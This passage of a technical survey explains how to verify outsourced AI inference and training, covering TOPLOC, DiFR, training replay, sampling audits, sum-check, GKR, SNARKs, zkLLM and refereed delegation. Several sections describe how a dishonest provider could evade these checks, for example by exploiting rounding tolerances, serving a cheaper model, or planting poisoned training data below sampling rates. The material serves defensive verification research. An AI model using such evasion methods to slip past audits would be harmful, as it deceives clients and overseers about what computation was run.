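4. The verifier rejects the reply if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects if the remaining digits differ too much on average where the exponents match.

The limit of 38 lies between the worst honest run and the most successful altered one in the tests:

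| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model, on different GPUs or with different software | at most 28 |
| The right model, with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests, but Ong and colleagues expect smaller changes, such as slightly adjusted weights, to be harder to detect. A provider can also write the reply with a cheap model, then run the finished text through the expensive model once to get genuine numbers for the record. TOPLOC can't detect this because it checks how the model processes the text, not how the provider chose each token.

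*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks the choice of tokens. It relies on a common way of sampling, in which the software draws a random number for each possible token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier that knows the seed can draw the same random numbers and work out which token the software should have picked.

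Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model gives "Paris" a score of 3.0 and "London" a score of 2.0. Adding the random numbers generated from the seed, 0.2 and 1.5, gives totals of 3.2 and 3.5, so the next token should be "London". If the provider's reply has "Paris" instead, the verifier records a gap of 0.3. If the totals had been 3.500 and 3.501, rounding in an honest run could easily have reversed the order, but the gap would have been only 0.001. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and rejects if the average is larger than honest runs produce.

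More than 98% of tokens matched between honest providers and the verifier. When a provider had quantized the weights from 16 bits to 4, about 300 tokens were enough to tell its replies from honest ones almost perfectly. Subtler changes take more tokens to detect, because even an altered model often produces more than 95% of the expected tokens. Detecting a provider that stored only the model's working memory in 8 bits typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. For one model, the average gap could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the promised 1.0 when the honest runs came from several types of hardware. The test did work when provider and verifier used the same hardware and software.

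Knowing the seed also makes the test harder to fool. Without it, the verifier can still measure how surprising a reply is on average, but Karvonen and colleagues defeated such a test by adjusting the altered model's temperature until the average matched. DiFR needs a provider that accepts the client's seed and reveals its sampling method. A verifier that tests only at temperature zero doesn't need a seed, but a dishonest provider could then serve the right model for requests at that temperature and a cheaper one for the rest.

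TOPLOC and DiFR both need the model's weights, so outsiders can use them only on models whose weights are public. If the weights are secret, only the company that owns the model can run the check.

### Replaying part of a training run

Training a model usually starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly in each of many steps, using a different batch of examples each time. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two honest runs with different random starts end with different but equally valid weights, so comparing the final models shows nothing. But a verifier that knows the weights before a step and the examples used in it can repeat that step and compare the resulting weights.

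The prover must first publish hashes of the weights at regular intervals, so that it can't change the weights after learning which steps the verifier will repeat. *OVIG* (2026) divides training into intervals this way, and the recorded end of each interval is the start of the next. If a prover secretly changes the weights, at least one interval won't lead from its recorded start to its recorded end.

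Anyone can replay a training step of Open-1B, a language model that the company Gensyn released in September 2026, and check that the result matches bit for bit. The replay can run on an ordinary computer, even though the original run used 48 GPUs. To make exact matches possible, Gensyn fixed the order of every sum, chose one rounding convention, and made all machines replace extremely small numbers with zero. It also computed each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, so that every type of machine draws the same numbers.

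Gensyn trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens, at about 4.7 million per step, or roughly 85,000 steps. No single home computer could replay them all, so the plan is for many people to check different steps. Training on the full cluster was about five times slower than with ordinary optimized software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used far fewer tokens than the makers of a comparable model, and Open-1B scores lower on benchmarks.

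*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a check that takes less computation. The system records a small fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. To change the weights between steps without altering the fingerprint, a trainer has to change a large number of them at once. Training a model with two billion weights under this system took at most 1.19 times as long as usual. In tests, the system caught nearly every attempt to add undeclared data in amounts large enough to poison a model. However, a program on the trainer's own machine signs the records, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it.

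### What a tolerance lets through

A verifier that can't demand identical bits has to accept small differences, and a dishonest prover can exploit them. Suppose a computation has 10,000 steps and the verifier accepts an error of up to ε in each. Honest rounding errors go in both directions and mostly cancel, so their total is typically no more than about 100ε, which is ε times the square root of the number of steps. A dishonest prover can push every step in the same direction and move the total by 10,000ε without failing any check.

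*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could use such a tolerance to change a model's output. The paper's system, AFTUNE, lets a client check a cloud company's work on a secret model by repeating small parts of that work inside a protected area of the company's processors. With a common 16-bit number format, the changes needed to alter an output were often no larger than the rounding differences between honest runs, so no threshold could separate the two. Using 32-bit numbers made the rounding differences 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and even the smallest successful attack could then be detected. Attacks on the weights during training were easier to detect because they needed changes far larger than rounding error, even in the 16-bit format.

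Setting a separate error limit for each operation leaves less room for wrong results to pass, since some operations accumulate more rounding error than others. *TAO* (2025) sets these limits by combining mathematical bounds on the error with measurements from honest runs.

The verifier also has to decide what counts as honest. In the DiFR experiments, one widely used program for running models ran the correct model at full precision but differed from the reference about as much as a deliberate reduction to 8 bits did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest runs. Including it would have made their test accept some reduced-precision models. *IMMACULATE* (2026), another audit for language models, treats using an 8-bit format as cheating when the provider has promised 16 bits, though a client who cares only about the quality of the replies might not mind.

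### How many results to check

Checking everything again costs too much in most of these cases, so verifiers audit a random sample. Suppose a fraction f of a large set of records is false, and a check always exposes a false record. One random check misses with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

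1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are wrong, a verifier who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The size of the set hardly matters, so 300 checks work as well for a billion records as for a hundred thousand. Rarer errors need more checks. If a fraction f of the records is wrong, the verifier needs about 3/f checks to keep the chance at 95%.

| Fraction of records that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
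|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A clean sample of 300 is good evidence that no more than about 1% of the records are false. In a set of a million, 10,000 could still be false. If only one record in the million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore works well against a provider that cheats often to save money, but it is unlikely to catch one that needs to cheat only once.

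A verifier can improve the odds of catching a poisoning attack by checking the points where training examples enter the computation, since the attacker has to change those examples. AFTUNE divides the computation into blocks, and Jin and colleagues calculate that one published attack, which used 1,401 poisoned examples, would affect at least 22 of the blocks at those points. Checking 10% of the blocks there would catch the attack 90% of the time.

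Fines can also discourage cheating that a sample would probably miss. If a provider saves $1 on each false result and the client checks 1% of results, cheating loses money on average once the fine exceeds $99. This works only if the client can collect the fine and the provider gains nothing from cheating beyond the money saved. Such a fine wouldn't deter someone who would pay a large sum to plant a single back door.

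The sample also has to cover the result itself. In *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)*, Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program that finds many prime numbers and adds them up. Finding the primes is nearly all the work, so checking a random selection of them exposes a provider that skipped some. But a provider that finds all the primes and then reports a false total passes all of these checks. To catch it, the verifier has to recompute the total at least some of the time.

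When the comparison is imperfect, the same formula also gives the chance of at least one false alarm against an honest provider. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of honest results, that chance is 95% over 300 checks. The verifier then has to count rejections instead of reacting to the first one. In 300 checks, an honest provider would have about three rejections, and a provider that falsified 1% of its results would have about six. These numbers are too close to tell the two providers apart reliably, so the verifier needs a larger sample or a more accurate comparison.

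### When both runs are wrong

An exact match shows that two runs carried out the same computation, not that the output is correct. If a language model gives a wrong date of birth at temperature zero, running it 1,000 times with batch-invariant kernels will produce the same wrong date each time. TOPLOC and DiFR would also correctly accept that reply, because it came from the promised model. Open-1B's auditors all use Gensyn's library of mathematical operations, so their results could match bit for bit even if the library had a bug.

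Ken Thompson described an extreme case in a 1984 lecture. A compromised compiler could add a back door whenever it compiled a computer's login program. It could also recognise its own source code and add the same trick to every new version of itself, so the back door would not appear in any source code. People who independently rebuilt the login program with that compiler would all get identical files, each with the back door. David Wheeler later worked out a defence, which is to compile the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the original compiler has not been compromised and its output is reproducible, the final file matches the original compiler bit for bit.

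Wheeler's defence works as long as the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick. Separately written programs are less likely to share a deliberate back door, but they can easily share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson measured how often this happens. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million more inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

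Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, there would have been only about 130 inputs on which two or more failed. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same unusual inputs. A majority vote among such programs can still help, but much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

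Unlike these students, language models often learn from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covered more than 350 models, using their answers on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

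Correlations of this size make agreement between models much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%. They choose the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, so they agree on a wrong answer on 1.3% of the questions. When they agree, they are right 98% of the time. If they are instead both wrong on 14% of the questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they are both right on 74% of the questions and agree on a wrong answer on 8.4%. When they agree, they are then right 90% of the time, so a shared answer is about five times as likely to be wrong as it would be if their errors were independent.

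## How can a weak computer check a long computation without repeating it?

A single false step can spoil the result of a billion-step computation, and a verifier who rechecks 300 steps at random will almost certainly miss it. Random checks are far more likely to catch the error if the prover first has to restate the computation in a form, such as polynomials, where one wrong value changes nearly all the others.

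Suppose the correct results of two steps are 3 and 5. The line 3 + 2X equals 3 at X = 0 and 5 at X = 1. If a prover reports 3 and 6 instead, the line becomes 3 + 3X. The first result is still correct, but the two lines differ everywhere except at X = 0. A verifier who compares them at one of a million values of X, chosen at random, will almost always see the difference.

The same is true of polynomials of higher *degree* (the highest power of X that occurs). Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, which can be zero at no more than d points. To keep the numbers small, the prover and verifier calculate modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The rule still holds, and X can take p values, so a random X exposes a wrong polynomial with probability at least 1 − d/p.

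The verifier still needs a correct value to compare with, but it can get one without repeating the whole computation. In the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised in 1990, the prover does nearly all of the work in a way that the verifier can test.

### The sum-check protocol

The protocol starts with a polynomial g in m variables. The prover claims to know the sum of g over all 2ᵐ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The verifier can compute g at any one point but doesn't have time to compute it at all 2ᵐ points.

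Take three variables and

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂x₃

For the inputs 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111, g equals 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 1 and 4, which add up to 11. Modulo p = 101, an honest prover proves this as follows:

1. The prover claims that the total is 11. It leaves x₁ as an unknown X and adds up g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. These give 0, 2, X and 2X + 2, so it sends their sum, 3X + 4. The verifier checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claim: 4 + 7 = 11. It then draws a random number, say 5, and works out 3 × 5 + 4 = 19.
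2. The prover now has to show that the total is 19 when x₁ = 5. It leaves x₂ as X, adds up g over the two settings of x₃, and sends 15X + 2. The verifier checks that 2 + 17 = 19, draws 3, and gets 47.
3. With x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, the prover sends g(5, 3, X) = 17X + 15. The verifier checks that 15 + 32 = 47, draws 4, and gets 83.
4. The verifier computes g(5, 3, 4) without help. It is 15 + 8 + 60 = 83, so the verifier accepts.

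Each round of the sumcheck protocol removes one variable and halves the number of terms in the sum. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) describes the protocol generally as turning a claim about 2ᴺ values of a polynomial into a claim about its value at a single random point.

Now suppose that the prover claims 12. It can't send the honest polynomial 3X + 4, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 11 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send something else, such as 4X + 4. With the same random numbers as before, the conversation might go like this:

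| Round | Honest polynomial | Polynomial sent | Verifier's check | Random number | Honest value there | Prover's value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3X + 4 | 4X + 4 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | 15X + 2 | 20X + 2 | 2 + 22 = 24 | 3 | 47 | 62 |
| 3 | 17X + 15 | 16X + 23 | 23 + 39 = 62 | 4 | 83 | 87 |

The prover passes the check in every round, but each round leaves it with another false claim to defend. At the end, the verifier computes g(5, 3, 4) = 83, which does not match the claimed value of 87, so it rejects.

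The prover could have avoided detection only by luck. In the first round, its polynomial agreed with the honest one at X = 0, so if the verifier had drawn 0, the remaining claim would have been true and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. The draw that would have saved it was again 0 in the second round and 8 in the third. The prover can influence which draw would save it by changing the polynomial it sends, but it has no control over the verifier's draw.

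This gives a bound on the chance of cheating. A prover that starts a round with a false claim has to send a polynomial that differs from the honest one. The two agree at no more than d points out of p, so the claim becomes true with probability at most d/p. The prover needs this to happen in at least one of m rounds, so it succeeds with probability at most

md/p

In the example, this is 3/101, or about 3%. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) prove the same bound for any polynomial and any prover, however powerful. Larger primes make the chance negligible. With 40 variables, degree 2 and a prime near 2⁶¹, it is less than one in 10¹⁶. The sum then has about a trillion terms, but the verifier needs only 40 short rounds and one evaluation of g.

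The verifier must reveal its random numbers one at a time. If the prover knew in advance that the first would be 5, it could send 59X + 27. The values at 0 and 1 are 27 and 86, which add up to 113, or 12 modulo 101, so the false claim passes. At X = 5 the polynomial gives 322, or 19 modulo 101, which is the honest value.

### From logic to polynomials

To use the protocol on something other than a sum, the prover and verifier have to translate the question into arithmetic. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. For example, "x₁ or x₂, and not x₃" becomes

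(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₃)

For inputs of 0 and 1, this polynomial equals 1 when they satisfy the formula and 0 when they don't, so its sum over all such inputs is the number of solutions, here 3. Sum-check also needs its values at inputs such as 5 or 47, which have no meaning in logic.

So a prover can convince a verifier of how many solutions a formula has, although nobody knows of a short certificate for that number. For the formula about Pythagorean triples, which has 7,824 variables, the protocol would take 7,824 rounds and use a prime larger than 2⁷⁸²⁴, so that the prime exceeds any possible count. An ordinary computer could do the verifier's part, but nobody knows a practical way for the prover to find the count.

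A claim that the first player can win a game such as Hex means that there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on. The translation into a polynomial uses a sum for "there is" and a product for "for every". Each product can double the polynomial's degree, so after 40 of them the prover's messages would be too long to read. Extra rounds between the others bring the degree back down. In these rounds, the prover can replace x² with x without changing any value that matters, because the two are equal when x is 0 or 1.

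Adi Shamir used these methods to prove that IP = PSPACE. *IP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every "yes" answer in an interactive proof. The theorem means these are exactly the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. IP can't include anything harder, because a computer with that much memory and unlimited time could work through every possible conversation and find the prover's best chance of convincing the verifier.

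According to MIT, Shamir's prover needs at least 2^(S log S) steps to prove the result of a computation that uses S bits of memory. Even if the computation uses only 100 bits and finishes in a thousand steps, the proof takes more than 10³⁰ steps, so the theorem was no help to someone who wanted to rent a computer and check its work.

### An efficient prover

In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum found a protocol, called GKR after their initials, in which the prover is efficient too. It works on a *circuit*, a fixed network of gates that each add or multiply two values. The gates form layers, with the inputs at the bottom and the output at the top, and each gate takes its two values from the layer below. Any program with a known limit on its running time can be converted into such a circuit.

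MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026) starts with a simpler protocol that fails. The prover states the two values that went into the output gate, and the verifier checks that they give the claimed output. If the output is wrong, at least one of the two values must be wrong too. The verifier guesses which one, asks what went into the gate that produced it, and continues down to the inputs, which it knows. This catches a dishonest prover only if every guess is right, and with 20 layers the chance of that can be as low as one in a million.

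GKR replaces the guesses with polynomials:

1. The prover runs the circuit. For each layer, it forms a polynomial that gives every gate's value, as the line 3 + 2X did for two values. A layer with a million gates needs 20 variables, one for each binary digit of a gate's number.
2. The prover claims a value for the output, which is the top layer's polynomial at one point.
3. Let V be the polynomial of one layer and W that of the layer below. Then for any point z,

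   V(z) = Σ [add(z, a, b) · (W(a) + W(b)) + mult(z, a, b) · W(a) · W(b)]

   where the sum runs over all pairs of gates a and b in the layer below. The polynomials *add* and *mult* describe the wiring. When z is the number of a gate, add(z, a, b) is 1 if that gate adds the values of a and b, and 0 if it doesn't; mult does the same for multiplication.
4. Sum-check reduces the claim about V(z) to claims about W at two random points.
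5. To stop the number of claims from doubling at each layer, the verifier uses the same random numbers to check both. The two sum-checks then end at the same two points of the next layer.
6. At the bottom, the claims concern the polynomial of the inputs, and the verifier evaluates it without help.

For a circuit of 20 layers with a million gates each, 20 million in total, the prover sends fewer than 5,000 numbers to prove the result. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for a circuit with S gates, d layers and n inputs, the prover's time is polynomial in S and the verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S. Like sum-check, the protocol needs no assumption about a dishonest prover's computing power.

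The verifier's work grows with the number of layers, so the method saves little on a computation where each step depends on the one before, such as hashing a file a billion times. The verifier must also evaluate the wiring polynomials, which is quick only if the wiring follows a short rule, for example that gate k takes its inputs from gates 2k and 2k + 1. For an irregular circuit, reading the wiring takes as long as running the circuit. The verifier can read the wiring in advance and keep a short summary, but can safely use that summary for only one proof.

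Later work removed the first condition but added an assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues report that Kalai, Raz and Rothblum found a two-message protocol for every polynomial-time computation, which is sound as long as certain encryption methods are secure. Programmers also made GKR practical for suitable circuits. Walfish and Blumberg reported in 2015 that for some classes of computation, the best version required only 10 to 100 times as much work from the prover as running the program.

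### Reading a proof at a few random places

In an interactive proof, the prover has to be available to answer questions. A *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP) is a written alternative. The prover records every value in the circuit and encodes the record as a much longer string, using polynomials to spread any error over a large part of it. The verifier then reads the string at a few random places.

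The PCP theorem showed in 1992 that a verifier can check a proof by reading a fixed number of its bits, however long the computation was. Walfish and Blumberg note that later refinements reduced that number to three. A three-bit check can still miss a false proof about half the time, but the verifier can repeat it, and twenty independent checks read only 60 bits in total.

The verifier still has to get the string. Micali (2000) points out in *Computationally Sound Proofs* that the string is longer than the record it encodes, so just receiving it takes more time than checking the record directly. The prover could keep the string and answer questions about single bits, but then nothing ties its answers to one fixed string, so a dishonest prover can make up whatever answers pass. Babai and colleagues proposed running a second copy of the prover separately and asking it one of the same questions,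 so that made-up answers would risk contradicting each other.

Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how to manage with a single prover, using a *Merkle tree* of hashes:

1. The prover cuts the string into pieces and hashes each one. It then hashes the results in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left, called the root.
2. The prover sends the root, which typically takes 32 bytes.
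3. The verifier picks random places in the string.
4. The prover sends the pieces at those places, along with the neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root.
5. The verifier recomputes the hashes. If they lead to the same root, it applies the PCP check to the pieces.

For a string of a trillion pieces, each requested piece comes with about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. To change a piece after sending the root, the prover would need a second piece with the same hash. Such pairs exist, because there are more possible pieces than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find one for a good hash function. Kilian's protocol is therefore an *argument*, meaning it is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

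Micali removed the need for the prover and the checker to exchange messages. The prover hashes the root to get the "random" places to check, then writes everything into a single file. The prover can't tailor the string to those places, because any change to the string changes the root and therefore the places. Anyone can check the file later without trusting someone else to have chosen the places fairly. Micali concluded that every computation has a short certificate of correctness.

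Without a verifier to interact with, though, the prover can try as often as it likes. Suppose a false proof has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. In a conversation, the prover would probably fail, and the verifier would stop trusting it. Alone, the prover could try a few million false proofs in private and publish one that passes. Designers of such systems therefore aim for a chance of error of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or less.

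Micali's proof of soundness assumes that the hash function is truly random. No real hash function is, and cryptographers have constructed artificial protocols that are secure with a random function but insecure with every real one. Goldwasser and colleagues considered the assumption doubtful for this reason, but practical systems now routinely rely on it.

| Method | Which provers it is sound against | What else it needs |
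|---|---|---|
| Sum-check, Shamir's protocol and GKR | All | Random numbers that the prover can't predict |
| PCP | All | A string that can't change once the verifier starts reading |
| Kilian's argument | Those with limited computing power | A hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same hash |
| Micali's certificates | Those with limited computing power | A hash function that behaves like a random one |

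### Succinct arguments

Walfish and Blumberg estimated that producing and checking one of the first PCPs would have taken thousands of years, and that storing it would have taken more bits than there are atoms in the universe. In modern systems, the prover still commits first and answers random questions afterwards, but uses much more compact encodings. Most of these systems are *SNARKs*, or succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. "Of knowledge" means that a prover who can produce a valid proof must have values that make the claim true, such as a full record of the computation.

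SNARKs differ in what users must trust. Pinocchio, a system from 2013, encrypts the verifier's questions once and reuses them for every later proof. This makes checking quick, but whoever generated the questions could forge proofs, so users must trust that party. Other designs use only hashes and don't need a trusted party to set them up. Many SNARKs use *elliptic curves*, which give small proofs, but someone with a large quantum computer could break them with Shor's algorithm and prove false claims.

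Thaler (2025) writes in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that the prover spends most of its time committing to the data and proving that the data has the right form. He argues that the fastest SNARKs shorten both steps by using sum-check and exploiting the fact that most programs repeat the same few operations many times.

*17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)*, from a16z crypto, distinguishes two properties that these proofs can have. A *succinct* proof is short and quick to check. A *zero-knowledge* proof reveals nothing about the prover's secret data. A proof can have either property without the other, but people often call them all "zero-knowledge proofs".

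Blockchains were among the first large users of succinct proofs. In a traditional blockchain, every full participant reruns every transaction and compares the result, so the same computation is repeated thousands of times. In a *ZK-rollup*, one operator runs a batch of transactions and publishes the new balances with a succinct proof, which everyone else checks instead of rerunning the transactions. a16z crypto notes that most of these proofs are not zero-knowledge, despite the name.

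A flaw in the proof system could let an operator invent money, so researchers have begun to check these systems by computer. Blockchains often store balances in a Merkle tree. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves that GKR is sound for checking changes to sparse Merkle trees. It builds on an earlier formal proof about sum-check, and a computer has checked the core of the argument.

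### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so it translates well into a circuit. But it performs billions of these operations for every token, and the prover has to do cryptographic work for each one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead of a SNARK at 1,000 times the original computation or more.

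| System | What it proves | Prover's time | Size of proof | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as reported by Anchuri and colleagues | One run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights | 388.3 seconds | 183 kB | 2.36 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The outcome of training a language model | 41–59 seconds | 17–20 MiB | less than 0.5 seconds |

The training figures come from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), whose tests used artificial data instead of a real training run. Its proof certifies the outcome of training, whereas older systems such as Kaizen require a separate proof for each step. This helps explain why certifying training appears to take less time than certifying a single run of a model.

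Some clients save no time by checking a proof. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion operations to produce a token, which a good graphics processor can perform in a small fraction of a second. A client with the weights and such a processor can therefore rerun the model for one token faster than they can check the zkLLM proof. The proof is useful to a client who lacks either, especially when the weights are secret, which rules out TOPLOC and DiFR. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can publish a hash of its weights and prove that each reply came from those weights without revealing them.

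Proving parts of a computation in parallel can shorten the wait for a proof. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately and uses hashes to show that each layer's output is the next layer's input. With enough machines, a company can prove all the layers at the same time. Each layer adds about 6.9 kB to the proof, but the tests only covered layers up to 768 numbers wide, and those of Llama-2-7B are 4,096 wide.

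These proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, so the prover first has to convert the model's floating-point weights. The proof then applies to the converted model, whose replies may differ slightly from the original's. Every honest run of the converted model gives exactly the same result, so the verifier doesn't need to allow for rounding differences.

Anchuri and colleagues also developed a check that cuts the prover's extra work from minutes to milliseconds by giving up most of the mathematical guarantee. The prover commits to the value of every neuron in the network. The verifier picks one output neuron at random and recomputes its value from the correct weights and the claimed values of the neurons that feed into it. It then picks one of those neurons at random and repeats the process until it reaches the input.

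Following a path works better than checking neurons at random, because when the provider used the wrong model, the errors usually showed up only in the later layers. In tests, the check always detected a model that behaved very differently from the promised one. Several attempts to forge values for a false output also failed, including one that used gradient descent, the usual method for training networks. Anchuri and colleagues conjecture that such forgeries are hard in general, but they have no proof. The check therefore lacks sum-check's guarantee, which also covers cheating strategies that nobody has thought of yet.

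### What a valid proof leaves open

A succinct proof shows that a specified program gives the claimed output on specified inputs. Like the other checks, it can't show that the program was the right one. For a neural network, the program includes the weights, which the verifier may know only by their hash. *NanoZK* has the verifier compare this hash with the one announced for the model. The client then knows which model produced the reply, but not whether the reply is true.

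The client's data may also be too large for the verifier to read, in which case the verifier has to work from a hash or an encoding of it. Babai and colleagues required the input to be in an error-correcting code, which spreads each change over many places. Without this encoding, a prover could change one entry in a large file and give a correct proof about the altered file, and a verifier who reads only a few places would not notice.

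The prover also has to follow the program it was given, even if a better one exists. Babai and colleagues give the example of showing that a large number is not prime. Quick tests can show this without finding any factors. But if the client's program finds a factor, a prover that used a quick test would have the right answer but no proof, because the proof has to include the factor.

Finally, the program has to spell out every step, and some steps take a lot of work to spell out. In Pantry, one of the systems that Walfish and Blumberg reviewed, reading or writing a single item in memory took the prover tens of thousands of times as much work as an addition, although later systems reduced this greatly. The program can be secret as long as its owner commits to it, as with secret weights. But nobody can write a physician's judgement or the outcome of a laboratory test as a list of additions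 and multiplications, so a proof has to take either one as an input.

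## Can two competing computers settle a dispute before a weak referee?

Succinct proofs require a lot of extra work from the prover. A client who can hire two provers can instead use *refereed delegation*, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed in 2011 and which takes much less work. Both provers run the whole program. If they agree on the output, the client accepts it. If they disagree, the client acts as a referee and determines which prover is wrong by running a single step of the program.

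### Finding the disputed step

Suppose a referee gives Alice and Bob the same program and input. Each runs the program for one billion steps, but they report different outputs. Both runs started from the same state, meaning the same contents of memory and processor, so their states diverged at some step along the way.

1. The referee asks both provers for a hash of the state after step 500,000,000.
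2. If the two hashes match, the referee continues with the second half of the run. If they differ, it continues with the first half.
3. The referee keeps halving the remaining stretch until it contains one step. The provers agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it.
4. The referee runs the step and rejects any prover whose next state is wrong.

If Alice made her only mistake at step 700,000,001, the search begins like this:

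| Round | State compared | Hashes | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After step 500,000,000 | Same | 500,000,001 to 1,000,000,000 |
| 2 | After step 750,000,000 | Different | 500,000,001 to 750,000,000 |
| 3 | After step 625,000,000 | Same | 625,000,001 to 750,000,000 |
| 4 | After step 687,500,000 | Same | 687,500,001 to 750,000,000 |

For a program of a billion steps, the search takes at most 30 rounds, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. A program a thousand times longer would need only ten more rounds.

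The state may fill many gigabytes, but the referee never has to read it all. Each hash is the root of a Merkle tree built over the memory, so for the last step the provers send only the few pieces of memory that the step uses, with their neighbouring hashes. For a program with T steps and S cells of memory, the referee's work grows only with log T + log S, according to *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019). Because of the hashing, the provers do about log S times as much work as the computation itself.

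The saving depends on at least one prover being honest, because the referee never checks the states on which the provers agree. If Alice and Bob report the same false output, there is no dispute and the referee accepts it.

Honest runs must also match bit for bit. Otherwise the search can end at a harmless rounding difference, and the referee rejects whichever prover's rounding differs from its own. Tolerating small differences can't help during the search, because comparing two hashes doesn't show how far apart the states are.

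The method extends to more than two provers. In the version that *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) attributes to Canetti and his co-authors, each search eliminates at least one prover, so p provers need at most p searches. One honest prover can therefore defeat any number of dishonest ones, but its work grows with their number. On a blockchain, an attacker can increase that work by entering the same dispute under many names.

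### Disputes on blockchains and in machine learning

Like a ZK-rollup, an *optimistic rollup* processes transactions away from the main blockchain, but it publishes the results without a proof. Anyone can challenge a result within a fixed period, with the blockchain as referee. In *BitVMX* (2024), which brings such disputes to Bitcoin, the two sides can split each disputed stretch of computation into more than two parts. With 32 parts, searching a billion steps takes 6 rounds instead of 30, but the prover must publish 31 new hashes in each round, or 186 in total. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) uses a similar search to decide between two versions of a blockchain's history, following two hash trees down to the first entry where they differ.

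Verde, which the company Gensyn presented in 2025, applies refereed delegation to machine learning. When two providers disagree about a trained model, the search first finds the training step where they diverged, then the operation within that step. The referee repeats only that operation. The method needs arithmetic that gives identical bits on different hardware, as did the replay of Open-1B's training.

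A referee can also use competing provers to judge how good a model is. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a researcher who wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact. Testing one prediction takes an expensive experiment. To estimate each model's error rate to within η, the researcher needs about 1/η² experiments, or 10,000 if η is one percentage point.

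With two provers, the researcher needs to run only one experiment herself. She chooses the 10,000 test cases, and both provers report the result of every experiment. If the reports differ anywhere, she runs one of the disputed experiments and uses the full report of the prover who got it right. As before, one prover must be honest, and an experiment must give the same result each time. The provers still have to run all 10,000 experiments or already know the results.

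Canetti and colleagues also consider a harder case, in which both models are so accurate that a random sample may contain no errors at all. With one experiment of her own, the researcher can still choose a model whose error rate is at most, say, 10% higher than the better one's. But the provers' work may grow exponentially with the input size, and the paper proves that no general method avoids this.

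### Who pays for checking?

An honest prover in a dispute has to be paid for running the whole program. Many systems pay checkers only when they catch someone cheating. If nobody cheats, checkers earn nothing and stop checking, which makes cheating safe.

Suppose checking a result costs $1 and catching a false one earns $100. Checking then loses money on average unless more than 1% of results are false. Checkers leave when the rate falls below 1%, which lets provers cheat more often, and return when it rises above 1%, so it settles at about 1%. A larger reward lowers this rate but can't bring it to zero. Kong and colleagues find this weakness in TrueBit, a market for computation on the Ethereum blockchain. They find that a prover does best by skipping the work in a small share of cases and reporting a random answer instead.

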